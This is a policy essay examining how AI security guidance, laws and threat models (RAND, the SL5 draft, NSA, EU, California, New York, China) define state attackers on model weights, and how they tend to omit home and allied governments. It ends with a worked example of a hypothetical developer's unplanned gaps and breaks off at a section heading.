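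The NSA followed in April 2024 with more specific advice. Its *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run AI systems someone else developed. The NSA says it wrote the guidance with owners of national security systems and defence companies in mind. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists the NSA's partners as CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

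Frontier developers are therefore not the main audience, though much of the advice on weights would suit them. The NSA recommends two-person control over access, storage in a separate and highly restricted zone, and protection against stray signals from the hardware. All three also appear in the draft SL5 standard.

"Malicious cyber actors" is a narrower phrase than "attackers", because "malicious" describes a motive. A British officer who copies a model under a warrant is an attacker to the developer, but the officer's government would hardly call the operation malicious. Readers who assume that friendly services mean well could therefore take the phrase to exclude them. The NSA probably didn't choose the adjective to protect anyone, since it is standard in the field.

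The NSA also tells organisations to require a threat model from the AI system's main developer and to use it when planning their own defences. A defence contractor that followed this advice would inherit the developer's list of attackers, including any gaps in it. A 2026 guide to AI supply chains from the NSA and its allies still refers readers to the document containing this advice, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

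The UK government proposed a code of practice in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The final version, from January 2025, is voluntary and asks developers and operators to analyse the threats to their systems. The government planned to use it to inform a global standard, and the European standards body ETSI published a specification based on it that April. In its response to the call for views, the government also promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems.

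### Intelligence agencies as authors

Five of the seven agencies that wrote the 2024 guidance are signals-intelligence agencies or parts of one. Such agencies intercept communications and break into networks abroad, and many also protect their own country's systems. The NSA does both for the United States. Britain's NCSC describes itself as "a part of GCHQ", the country's signals-intelligence agency. The Australian, Canadian and New Zealand centres are also parts of their countries' signals-intelligence agencies. The other two agencies, CISA and the FBI, are not, though the FBI carries out domestic surveillance.

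There is an innocent explanation for why these agencies don't mention themselves. They write the guidance because they understand state attacks better than almost anyone. Dave Luber, the NSA's cybersecurity director, described the agency as "uniquely positioned" to provide this kind of advice and threat analysis. The omission is also unremarkable given the intended readers, because someone who runs a classified American system has no reason to plan for theft by the NSA.

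The wording would be vague even if no intelligence agencies were involved. Eighteen governments, including France, Israel, Nigeria and the United States, could not easily agree on a list of hostile countries, and general wording meant they didn't have to try. The French and German agencies behind the 2023 guidelines are defensive bodies, separate from their countries' foreign intelligence services. They accepted the same text as GCHQ and the NSA, which suggests that the wording didn't depend on a wish to hide anything.

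The critical explanation is that an agency that might want a company's secrets has no incentive to teach the company how to resist it. Neither document advises developers on how to check a government order, limit what they hand over, or find out whether a cloud supplier has received such an order. The 2024 guidance also directs American organisations to report incidents to CISA or the FBI, which is sensible after a Chinese intrusion but little help to a company that suspects the US government.

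The technical advice gives little support to the suspicion that agencies are protecting their own access. Two-person control and isolated storage hinder attackers from any country, so an agency that wanted to keep its own access would be unwise to recommend them so widely. The allegations about Dual_EC_DRBG are a reason to check an agency's encryption standards carefully, but these documents don't introduce a new encryption method.

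The criticism is more convincing in a milder form, which assumes only that none of the drafters had a reason to bring up friendly governments, not that they acted in bad faith. If so, the guidance is good evidence of how to protect weights but very poor evidence of whether friendly intelligence services would try to take them.

### The EU code leaves the choice to the developer

The European Commission released its code of practice on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

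The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires each company that signs it to write a "Security Goal" specifying which threat actors its defences should stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and must take account of what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later. A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one.

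The minimum list does not include states. They are covered only as "other expected threat actors", so a state is in scope only if the developer expects it to attack. A developer whose model could help design weapons or automate research would struggle to argue that no state would be interested, but it still chooses which states to include. One Californian developer could write "Chinese and Russian intelligence services" and another "any operation at OC4". Both would have set a goal, but only the second goal would cover the NSA and GCHQ.

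The company must then explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its Model Report must set out the Security Goal, the defences, and how the defences meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's study. This gives an outsider a chance to question the company's list of attackers. An official in Brussels may be more likely than one in Washington to notice that a Californian company's list omits American intelligence services, because those services are foreign to the EU.

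European officials are less well placed to press Mistral, a company in Paris, about French intelligence. The AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, so France could still use its own law to demand a model from Mistral, whatever the company had promised in its Security Goal.

Secrecy law can also limit what the AI Office learns. Companies must send the full Model Report, but they may black out passages if a national security law they are subject to requires it. An American company under a classified order could remove whatever the order covered, and the AI Office might not know that anything relevant was missing.

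The rule for incident reports is stricter. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved, except in exceptional circumstances. It may redact details only as far as other EU law requires. If a US order forbade an American company to discuss the breach, the company would almost certainly follow that legal duty over its voluntary commitment to the EU.

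That conflict may never arise, because a company that obeys an order has arguably suffered no breach. If an intelligence service breaks in secretly, the five-day limit applies only once the company discovers the break-in or has reasonable grounds to suspect it, so the most skilful services are the most likely to go unreported.

The Code describes defences more precisely than attackers. Companies must keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the files, and check the backgrounds of staff who could reach them. They must also expressly authorise the people and software that need access, and review those permissions at least every six months. This access rule would exclude foreign spies, domestic spies and curious colleagues alike, because none of them would have permission.

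### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) is a binding law that took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

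On its own, "internal or external parties" includes every government, but other parts of the law narrow it. A framework under SB 53 is meant to manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

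The law explicitly excludes activity by the developer's home state, but only if that activity is lawful. If a federal agency lawfully obtained a model and caused a disaster with it, the law would not cover that risk. It does cover risks from unlawful federal activity and from anything the British or French governments do. RAND's scores also cover foreign allies, but mostly leave out the home state.

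The clause probably has little to do with theft. States have limited power to regulate the federal government, and without the exclusion a developer might have to treat the Pentagon's use of its model as a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion next to one for information that is already public, which suggests that legislators were defining what the law covers. Even so, a California company's lawyers could reasonably advise that its framework need not discuss lawful federal demands.

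Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An intelligence service, whether Chinese or American, could therefore copy a company's best model and study it for years without hurting anyone, and the company would have no duty under that provision to report the theft. The EU code is much stricter because it treats the exfiltration itself as reportable.

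When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The state may pass reports to the federal government after weighing the risks to security and trade secrets. If a company suspected a federal agency, its report could therefore reach that agency.

A company may also omit details from its published framework to protect national security or comply with federal law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

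The law encourages precision in one respect, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If it promises protection from "all state attackers", the promise has to cover every state. A cautious lawyer might respond by narrowing the promise to foreign states, which would at least make the exclusion of the developer's own government explicit, so that readers could question it.

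The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, described attackers by capability. It would have required developers to reduce the risk of unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", a phrase that covers the NSA as well as Russian military intelligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The original wording shows that a legislature can set a high standard without naming countries, but it had the same problem as SB 53 because it applied only to "unauthorized" access.

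### What "unauthorised" leaves out

SB 53 defines "model weight", "deploy" and "property", but not "unauthorized", which could mean without the developer's permission or without legal authority. The table applies both meanings to a developer in California.

| How a government gets the weights | Did the developer permit it? | Did US law permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A US agency buys a copy under a contract | Yes | Yes |
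| A US agency serves a valid order and the company complies | Yes, under compulsion | Yes |
| A US agency serves a valid secret order on the company's cloud supplier | No | Yes |
| A US agency breaks in under a classified authority | No | Possibly |
| A US officer bribes an engineer without any legal authority | No | No |
| A British agency breaks in under a British warrant | No | No |

The two meanings lead to different answers for the secret order to a supplier, and possibly for the break-in under a classified authority. The developer also knows least in these cases. When the company itself receives the order, both meanings lead to the same answer, because the law allows the transfer and the managers carry it out.

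Engineers who design access controls use the first meaning. The NSA's guidance, for example, recommends role-based controls to "limit access to authorized personnel only", and the organisation running the system assigns the roles. The EU code uses the same meaning when it tells companies to authorise particular people and software. Under this meaning, an intelligence officer with a warrant but no account on the system is an intruder.

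The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, supports that reading up to a point. It prohibits access to computers "without authorization" but separately exempts lawfully authorised investigative and intelligence work by American agencies. Congress would have had little need for the exemption if "authorization" already covered such work. SB 53's sentence about weights has no such exemption, so a court might decide that permission has to come from the developer.

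But a court would also see the federal exclusion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and it would be reluctant to read a state law as treating a valid federal order as a security failure. The safest conclusion is that the duty covers secret federal access without legal authority but not lawful federal demands. It is unclear whether the duty covers secret access with legal authority. A developer would struggle to apply the distinction because it can't check the legality of an operation it doesn't know about.

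Allied governments are easier to classify. A British warrant does not permit anyone to enter a network in California, even if it satisfies British law. But British law can authorise access to a copy in a London data centre, so whether access is "unauthorised" can depend on where a company stores the file.

The word also applies only to the moment of transfer. Suppose a federal agency lawfully obtains a model and a contractor later steals it from the agency. The theft doesn't involve the developer's systems, so it could happen without any fault in the cybersecurity practices that developers describe under SB 53.

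### The US list of foreign adversaries

Federal policy on protecting AI developers also describes attackers in general terms. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked defence, homeland-security and commerce officials and the intelligence agencies to help leading American developers protect their work. The plan mentioned malicious cyber actors and insider threats without specifying the nationality of either. It treated the intelligence agencies as helpers, as do most of the proposals for SL5.

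A more exact list exists for a different purpose. A 2019 executive order let the Commerce Department block risky transactions in information and communications technology involving foreign adversaries, and the department named those adversaries in January 2021. The current list is in the online edition of federal regulations, as the eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*. In the version of 7 August 2026 it consists of:

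- China, including Hong Kong and Macau
- Cuba
- Iran
- North Korea
- Russia
- the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, under the label "Maduro Regime"

To be on the list, a foreign government or person must have acted in ways "significantly adverse" to American security or the safety of Americans, either over a long period or in serious individual cases. The Secretary of Commerce decides, using sources such as the National Security Strategy and intelligence assessments.

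The first condition for being listed is that the government is foreign, so the United States can never qualify, whatever one of its agencies does to an American company. The second is conduct that American officials regard as seriously hostile. An ally could meet this condition in theory, but it would then no longer be an ally in any useful sense. Friendly states are therefore absent because the list is meant to name hostile governments, and their absence is not a finding about whether they spy.

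The list does not take skill into account. It includes Cuba but not Britain, France or Israel, which are all far more capable of a sophisticated cyber operation. A developer that used the list to plan its defences would prepare for attacks from Cuba but not from France, or from the many countries that are neither allies nor adversaries, such as India and Brazil.

The Justice Department also keeps a list, set out in the eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern*, which it uses to restrict access to Americans' sensitive data. To be listed, a country must meet the same test of hostile conduct and also pose a significant risk of exploiting the data. The list is nearly identical to the Commerce Department's, except that it names Venezuela, whereas the Commerce Department names Maduro.

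In October, the US Treasury proposed rules for screening American investment in China, Russia and other countries (Shalal, 2026, *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions*). The list no longer includes Venezuela, because Maduro is no longer in power. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December.

That change does not reflect a new view of Venezuela's hackers. Governments update these lists when relations change, which suits trade and investment policy but not security planning. The Commerce Secretary can amend the adversary list with immediate effect and without consulting the public, whereas a developer needs years to build an isolated data centre. A company that waited until a country was listed to defend against it would start much too late.

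### China's framework as the mirror case

For a developer in Hangzhou, such as DeepSeek, the domestic intelligence services are Chinese and the NSA is the foreign threat. The Chinese authorities published the first version of their AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Both are non-binding guidance.

The first version warned that attackers could steal or tamper with a model's parameters, but didn't say who they might be. It discussed foreign states separately, as a threat to developers' supply chains, warning that certain countries might use export restrictions and other one-sided measures to cut off chips, software and tools. It named no country, though Chinese readers would have thought of the United States.

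That silence would probably not reassure American readers about Chinese intelligence. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. If a Chinese intelligence service asked DeepSeek for the weights of an unreleased model, its access would be lawful and, in the legal sense, authorised. A framework designed to stop theft would not help DeepSeek with such a request.

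The comparison has limits, because a Chinese company has much less room to refuse its government than an American one does. American agencies need a specific legal power before they can compel a company, and the company can challenge many orders in court and sometimes win. These differences affect how often a government is likely to get what it wants, but not how to read the documents. A reader who notices that a Chinese text on stolen models leaves out the Chinese state should also notice that the American and British texts leave out their own governments.

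## Does leaving friendly states unmentioned exclude them

A Californian developer could read RAND's study, the draft SL5 standard, Anthropic's policy and the NSA's guidance without once finding the NSA or GCHQ named as a possible thief of its weights. A critic might conclude that these documents exclude friendly states in practice, whatever their definitions allow. The argument goes like this:

1. The published documents determine which attackers developers expect.
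2. The documents describe state attackers as foreign or hostile.
3. Developers build defences only against the attackers they expect.
4. Developers therefore have no defences against friendly services.

Each premise is partly true, but the conclusion is too strong. Most of the formal definitions are broad enough to cover friendly intelligence services. But they also let developers ignore those services, and most writing about stolen models encourages developers to think only of rival states.

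### Testing the argument

The documents and AI developers influence each other. Anthropic measures its recommended security against RAND's SL4, and the SL5 draft copies RAND's description of the strongest attackers. Security staff at leading AI companies helped Thiergart and colleagues with that draft, and any of them could have suggested a warning about the home state. If none did, the omission may reflect what developers already believed.

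Nevo and colleagues also offer their scores only as a rough check for organisations developing their own threat models. The documents therefore work more like defaults, which a large security team can depart from but a small team with a deadline probably won't.

The premise about foreign or hostile attackers is the weakest. RAND defines OC5 by staff, budget and infrastructure, and Anthropic refers to "top-tier states". On a plain reading, both descriptions include the NSA. A defender of the documents could add that a definition by capability is better than a list of names because it stays accurate if an alliance breaks down and doesn't require anyone to accuse an ally.

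That reply is right about the definition, which includes a state with power over the company. But defences based on RAND's scores may still fail against such a state, because the scores mostly assume a foreign state working in secret.

The SL5 draft's phrase "nation-state adversaries" is harder to classify. Security engineers use "adversary" for anyone who attacks a system, while diplomats use it for a hostile country, so the two groups could disagree about which states the phrase covers.

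Defences often stop attackers nobody had in mind, so developers do not defend only against the attackers they expect. An isolated network, for example, hinders GCHQ whether or not the developer has considered GCHQ.

Even so, an unexpected attacker can find a gap, as Microsoft's experience suggests. In *Protecting customer data from government snooping*, Smith (2013), the company's general counsel, said Microsoft had long used encryption to protect its customers from criminals and hackers. After press reports that governments were intercepting traffic between companies' own data centres across the industry, Microsoft promised to encrypt this traffic for all its key services by the end of 2014, so evidently it hadn't already been encrypting all of it. Ordinary criminals would probably have struggled to tap those links, so the company may have had little reason to protect them before. Smith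 said Microsoft had no direct evidence of a breach by any government.

A weaker version of the argument passes these tests. Following the documents alone will probably protect a developer from a friendly intelligence service that behaves like a foreign spy, but not from one that uses its special advantages.

### Four definitions applied to six cases

The documents and lists define a state attacker by its capability, by whether it is foreign, by whether it is on a named list, or by whether it belongs to a safety regime. The table applies each definition to six cases, and its entries are inferences from the wording. "Named list" means the US Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, and the last column covers Anthropic's proposal that members of a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats.

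| Case | Capability | Foreignness | Named list | Safety regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developer and the NSA | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear if the US joins |
| US developer and GCHQ | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered unless Britain joins |
| French developer and the NSA | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered unless the US joins |
| Chinese developer and China's Ministry of State Security | Covered | Not covered | Covered, absurdly | Unclear if China joins |
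| Home official acting outside the law | Depends on the resources the official controls | Not covered | Not covered | Arguably covered even if the home state joins |
| Ally's service acting on a tip from the home service | Covered, but probably underestimated | Covered | Not covered | Covered unless the ally joins |

No such regime exists yet, so for now the last column covers every attacker that is strong and plausible enough to count.

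Definitions based on capability have the widest coverage because they include every intelligence service in the table, whatever its nationality. Definitions that require the attacker to be foreign include allies but always leave out the home state. A list of named hostile countries never includes allies.

The American list of state attackers reflects Washington's point of view and makes sense only from there. A developer in Hangzhou that copied it would prepare for attacks by its own security ministry and ignore the NSA. A list written in Beijing would presumably include the NSA and leave out the ministry. A developer in Paris that copied the American list would also ignore the NSA, even though it is, for a French company, an exceptionally skilled foreign service.

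Even a definition based on capability is hard to apply to a home-government official acting outside the law. Suppose a senior official wants a copy of an unreleased model to use against political opponents. With only a friend inside the company to help, the official might have about the resources of an OC2 attacker, plus an insider. If the official can misuse an agency's hackers, the same plan becomes an OC4 operation. A safety regime wouldn't help much either, since someone willing to break the home country's law would probably break the regime's rules too. The developer could take the official to court, but only after discovering what had happened.

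The last case is a hypothetical one in which the NSA finds an unfixed flaw while testing a Californian company's network and passes it to GCHQ, which uses it to break in. RAND's assumption of a foreign state working in secret seems to hold, because GCHQ is foreign. But the operation starts with knowledge that the company gave to its home government, so an estimate of the attacker's capability based on GCHQ's own resources would probably be too low.

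A directive from President Trump blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic took the models offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply. As O'Brien describes it, the directive put British and Russian users in the same category. If a Californian developer used that category to decide who might steal its models, it would have to include Britain.

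### Whom the AI debate names

Writers who worry about the theft of AI secrets mostly name rival states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects in Situational Awareness that AI will become the top priority of "every intelligence agency in the world". That would include the British and French agencies, but the countries he goes on to discuss are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He treats the American government as a protector, arguing that only it has the skills to keep such secrets and that the NSA or a similar agency should constantly test developers' defences.

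Aschenbrenner also lists feats that show what intelligence services can do, without saying who performed them. Two of them, planting trapdoors in encryption schemes and getting into an isolated atomic weapons programme, closely resemble Dual_EC_DRBG and Stuxnet, which press reports attribute at least partly to the United States. As in RAND's study, American operations appear to serve as evidence of how dangerous states are, but the United States is not listed as a dangerous state.

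In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) names China first and then Russia. He recommends government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff and a classification system that would make the most dangerous models state secrets. He also supports a bill that would have the NSA write a security playbook for AI developers, and he wants the FBI's counter-intelligence division to cooperate. Arnold is a political scientist who has written books on government secrecy and whistleblowers, and he mentions the harms of excessive secrecy in the article, but he doesn't ask whether the agencies might misuse what they learn about the companies. If a scholar with his background doesn't raise this question, a busy security engineer is unlikely to.

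Other writers have a similar picture of the thief. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses theft by a rival superpower, and gives the hypothetical example of an AI company employee who visits an "adversarial country" and can't leave until they have told officials about confidential research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* focuses on Chinese hackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a broad research agenda, mentions "key adversaries" without naming them, but it does so when discussing the loss of a country's technological lead, which suggests that they are foreign countries.

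*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also identifies "nation-state adversaries" as a threat, but one unusual question it lists for future research is whether strong security might be harmful because it prevents other countries from seeing what a developer is doing. The question implies that some outside governments may have a legitimate interest in looking. However, it concerns openness between countries and doesn't treat a friendly government as a possible thief.

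Writers mention home governments more often when they worry about the abuse of AI. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that powerful AI could help a small group seize control of a country. Its *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely culprits, and warns that this could happen even in established democracies. The longer version, *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes how a head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI could use its strategic advice to plan a takeover.

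Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also warned that democracies could misuse AI. His essay on the technology's risks identifies China's government as the primary concern, but also lists democracies that are competitive in AI, and AI companies themselves, as potential misusers (Euronews, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic's public security plans don't name its home government as a threat, but its chief executive has acknowledged that such a government could be dangerous.

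Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, comes closest to joining the two worries. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he argued that developers can't reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. He also said he was "quite worried" about a government gaining exclusive control over such a powerful technology, and pointed to documented cases of extreme government abuse. He proposed building systems that keep the government accountable, but did not suggest adding it to the list of attackers.

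People who fear abuse don't talk much about theft because a government that controls an AI company by law, or simply buys its products, doesn't need to steal anything. Theft also doesn't give the thief exclusive access, because the developer still has the original. For the takeovers that Forethought describes, legal control of a company would be more useful than a stolen copy of its model. But an official who can't get legal control might steal a copy instead, and a secret copy would let that official use the model without the developer seeing how. Writers who focus on abuse and writers who focus on theft both spend little time on this case.

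### Two precedents that exempted nobody

The internet industry faced a similar choice in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards for the internet, discussed the problem at a meeting in Vancouver that November and set out its conclusion in a document the following May. The title of The Register's article, *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014), strongly suggests that its journalists thought the IETF had the NSA in mind.

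*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), also known as RFC 7258, doesn't name the NSA. It defines pervasive monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance that gathers the content of messages or information about them. Pervasive monitoring differs from other surveillance in its very large scale and its lack of particular targets. The paper calls it an attack in a technical sense, meaning behaviour that subverts the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement. The term applies whatever the motive, which might be national security, legal commercial tracking or crime.

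Farrell and Tschofenig exempt nobody because every group uses the same techniques. Engineers can't block the worst attackers while letting others through, "no matter how benevolent some might consider them to be", since a weakness left open for a friendly intelligence service is open to everybody else. They add that techniques once available only to very rich organisations tend to spread, so defences against them will eventually be useful against a wider range of attackers.

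This reasoning applies to much of what an AI developer does, since many of the attack methods in RAND's study work equally well for any country. It holds even though weight theft is targeted and pervasive monitoring isn't, because it depends on the techniques being the same, not on their scale. It doesn't hold when the techniques differ, as with a court order and a burglary, which a company can easily tell apart and treat differently. The IETF left the legal and political side of surveillance to others.

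A developer could also borrow the IETF's definition of an attack, which depends on whether the affected party agreed. A secret order to the developer's cloud supplier would then count as an attack on the developer, even if the order were legal. This would remove the ambiguity in "unauthorised", the word California's law uses, for planning purposes, but it wouldn't change what the law requires.

The IETF doesn't require its standards to include a section on pervasive monitoring, but the people who write them need a good answer if someone asks whether it is relevant and how they considered it. An AI company could apply the same rule to friendly governments without publishing anything.

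The IETF writes standards for users in every country, so any government is friendly to some of them and hostile to others. It would have been hard to choose which governments to exempt as friendly. A developer, by contrast, has a single home state, and its security team may naturally see that state as on its side.

Microsoft did have a home state, the United States. In December 2013, Smith wrote that government snooping might now be an "advanced persistent threat", the security term for skilled attackers, usually working for a state, who stay inside a network for a long time. He referred only to "some governments". In *Microsoft Vows to Combat Government Cyber-Spying*, eWeek nevertheless took him to mean the NSA.

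Smith wanted governments to use "legal process rather than technological brute force", and Microsoft prepared for both. It expanded its encryption to guard against covert interception and adopted Perfect Forward Secrecy, which uses temporary keys so that someone who steals a long-term key can't read old messages. It promised to tell business and government customers about legal orders concerning their data, and to challenge in court any gag order that prevented this. It would also object, where the law allowed, to demands for those customers' content stored in another country. It planned centres in Europe, the Americas and Asia where government customers could check its source code for back doors.

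An AI developer could divide the work the same way, with engineers working against covert access and lawyers dealing with legal orders. But Microsoft had a stronger commercial reason to act than most AI developers do, because the data belonged to its customers, many of them abroad, and they were worried. Model weights belong to the developer, and a customer in Germany may not care much whether the NSA has a copy. It may take a scandal to create the same pressure, as it did in 2013.

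### Lawful access and the power of the home state

Perhaps the most natural reason to leave out the home state is that security teams try to stop theft, and a government with a valid order isn't stealing. Events in 2026 also suggest that the US government can get much of what it wants openly, so it may see little point in breaking in. On 26 June, OpenAI said it would restrict its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien). The same day, the administration allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use the two developers' new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

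However, these powers concern who may use a model, not who holds the weights. Officials who have a lawful route can also still take another one. In 2013, American technology companies were already answering legal orders, yet the press reported that governments were intercepting the companies' traffic without warrants. Officials might prefer a covert route if they expect a court to refuse, or if they don't want the company to know what interests them. The argument that lawful access isn't theft doesn't apply to an official who acts outside the law.

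Some people would say that planning is pointless because no company can resist its own state, and Anthropic's compliance with the June directive gives this view some support. The state can also use physical force. Ladish writes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that good network security doesn't matter if people can walk into a data centre and leave with the hard drives.

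This would be a good reason not to promise protection from the home state, but it doesn't justify failing to plan. Farrell and Tschofenig point out that a defence can be useful without preventing an attack, if it makes the attack more expensive or easier to detect, or forces a secret attacker to act openly. If a developer's defences lead an intelligence service to serve an order instead of hacking, the developer may still lose the weights, but it will know who has them, and its lawyers may be able to challenge the order. The claim that resistance is hopeless also doesn't apply to allies. A company in Paris has every right to keep out the NSA, and might get help from the French government.

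### Whether allies would bother

Allies have less reason to steal a model than rivals do, because they can often get access by asking. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests new American models. But this access depends partly on Washington. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes the stated aim as making sure American systems are secure before the companies share the models with partners.

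A delay to testing is a minor dispute between allies, and nothing suggests that Britain considered theft. But it shows that an ally can't count on open access to the newest models, which are also the ones most worth stealing. Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that an unreleased model could be very valuable if it speeds up AI research. In his example, a model makes research five times faster, and a country that is behind steals it to overtake the leader. His argument covers any "lagging country", so by that description France and Britain have a motive too, although they would risk a valuable relationship by acting on it.

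The public record doesn't help separate allies from rivals. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The lack of known cases is no more a reason to leave out Britain than to leave out China. Ladish argues that most state attacks never come to light. Some of the evidence comes from a friendly service, the NSA. Most entries on its leaked target lists don't match any publicly disclosed attack.

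It is still reasonable to think China is more likely than Britain to attack an AI developer, and a developer with a limited budget should deal with the more likely attacker first. But this is a reason to rank allies lower on the list rather than omit them, so that their ranking can rise if relations change.

### The cost of naming them, and the possibility of private plans

Developers also have practical reasons not to offend governments. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. According to IST, the SL5 Task Force wants lasting collaboration between the US government and AI companies, and wants to propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where developers and national security agencies would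 share threat information. A company that publicly listed the NSA alongside Russian military intelligence might worry about losing its place in these arrangements, or its government contracts.

Nobody knows how likely a government is to retaliate against a company over a line in a threat model, but the company can avoid that risk without leaving the attacker out. Neither the IETF nor Microsoft named the NSA, and Microsoft even offered governments a look at its source code in the same announcement that compared government snooping to malware. A developer could write that it plans for covert access by "any state, including those with which we have good relations". Officials might dislike this wording, but it accuses nobody. The risk of retaliation therefore explains why a company would avoid naming a friendly intelligence service, but not why it would leave friendly states out of its threat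 model altogether.

The wording needs to be that clear. Journalists in 2013 could guess whom Smith meant by "some governments" because the Snowden leaks were in the news. Readers of an AI company's framework have no such context and may take "state actors" to mean only the usual rivals.

Finally, a developer may have plans that it doesn't publish, because publishing them could help an intelligence service get around them. Anthropic redacts some sensitive details from its public Risk Reports, including details about organisations it works with, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "not designed to be comprehensive". Outsiders can't rule out that its security team has a thorough plan for keeping out the NSA.

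But nobody outside the company can confirm it either, and Microsoft's unfinished encryption in 2013 suggests that even a large company with experienced engineers can overlook an attacker, or decide that the defence isn't worth the money, until newspapers report on it. A company also has to tell its staff about some parts of a plan. An engineer approached privately by an FBI agent needs to know whether to call the company's lawyers, and can't learn that from a document only the security chief has read. A company has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret, but it could still say publicly that its threat model covers every state, since this would tell an intelligence service almost nothing.

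## What a developer who follows these documents leaves unplanned

Suppose an AI developer called Alder is based in San Francisco, with a research office in London and a data centre in Norway. It adopts the published documents as its whole security plan. It aims to stop the operations RAND classes as OC5, builds to the draft SL5 standard, follows the NSA's advice on incidents and publishes the framework that California requires. Alder does all of this well, so a Chinese or Russian intelligence service would find it very hard to break into.

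The plan still has gaps if the government is American, British or Norwegian. Most of them can be fixed cheaply by writing something down. Nobody has published prices for this kind of work, so any cost estimates are rough.

### Writing the threat model

Alder starts by copying RAND's description of an OC5 attacker. The description fits the NSA, but it doesn't cover where Alder keeps its weights or which country's police could enter the building. Alder's managers may therefore approve the Norwegian site for its cheap electricity without noticing that the Norwegian government could search it.

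The cheapest remedy is to add a jurisdiction line for each site. Alder's might look like this:

| Site | What Alder keeps there | Who has legal power over it | What that power reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Main copy of the weights, keys, most staff | United States | Everything Alder controls, usually including files abroad |
| London | Researchers and their terminals, no weights | United Kingdom | The office, its equipment and the people in it |
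| Norway | A second copy of the weights | Norway | The building, the machines, the landlord and local staff |

A lawyer in each country could check the table in a few days, and Alder would have to update it when it opened or moved a site. The table doesn't stop anyone, but after seeing it Alder might decide to keep its best model out of Norway and run only less valuable ones there. Alder would lose some computing capacity, but this would remove the problem completely.

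### Hiring staff

The next gap is in how Alder screens its employees. Under the SL5 draft, people in sensitive jobs report foreign contacts, and at the next level up they also give notice of travel. The NIST text that the draft builds on also suggests checking the citizenship and nationality of outside developers. These measures are all meant to find ties to other countries.

It isn't clear what "foreign" means in London. If it means foreign to Alder, an American researcher there needn't report a meeting with a CIA officer. If it means foreign to the employee, a British researcher needn't report a meeting with a British intelligence officer, who is probably the person most likely to approach them in London. The researcher might agree to help, or might refuse and tell nobody, and the officer could then try a colleague.

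Alder can fix this by changing the rule to cover any unexpected approach from an official of any government about the weights or the people who can reach them. This costs almost nothing, but managers could misuse the rule to find whistleblowers. Alder should therefore have an outside lawyer receive the reports, and should state that the rule doesn't restrict anyone's legal right to report wrongdoing or override a legal duty of secrecy.

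### Choosing suppliers

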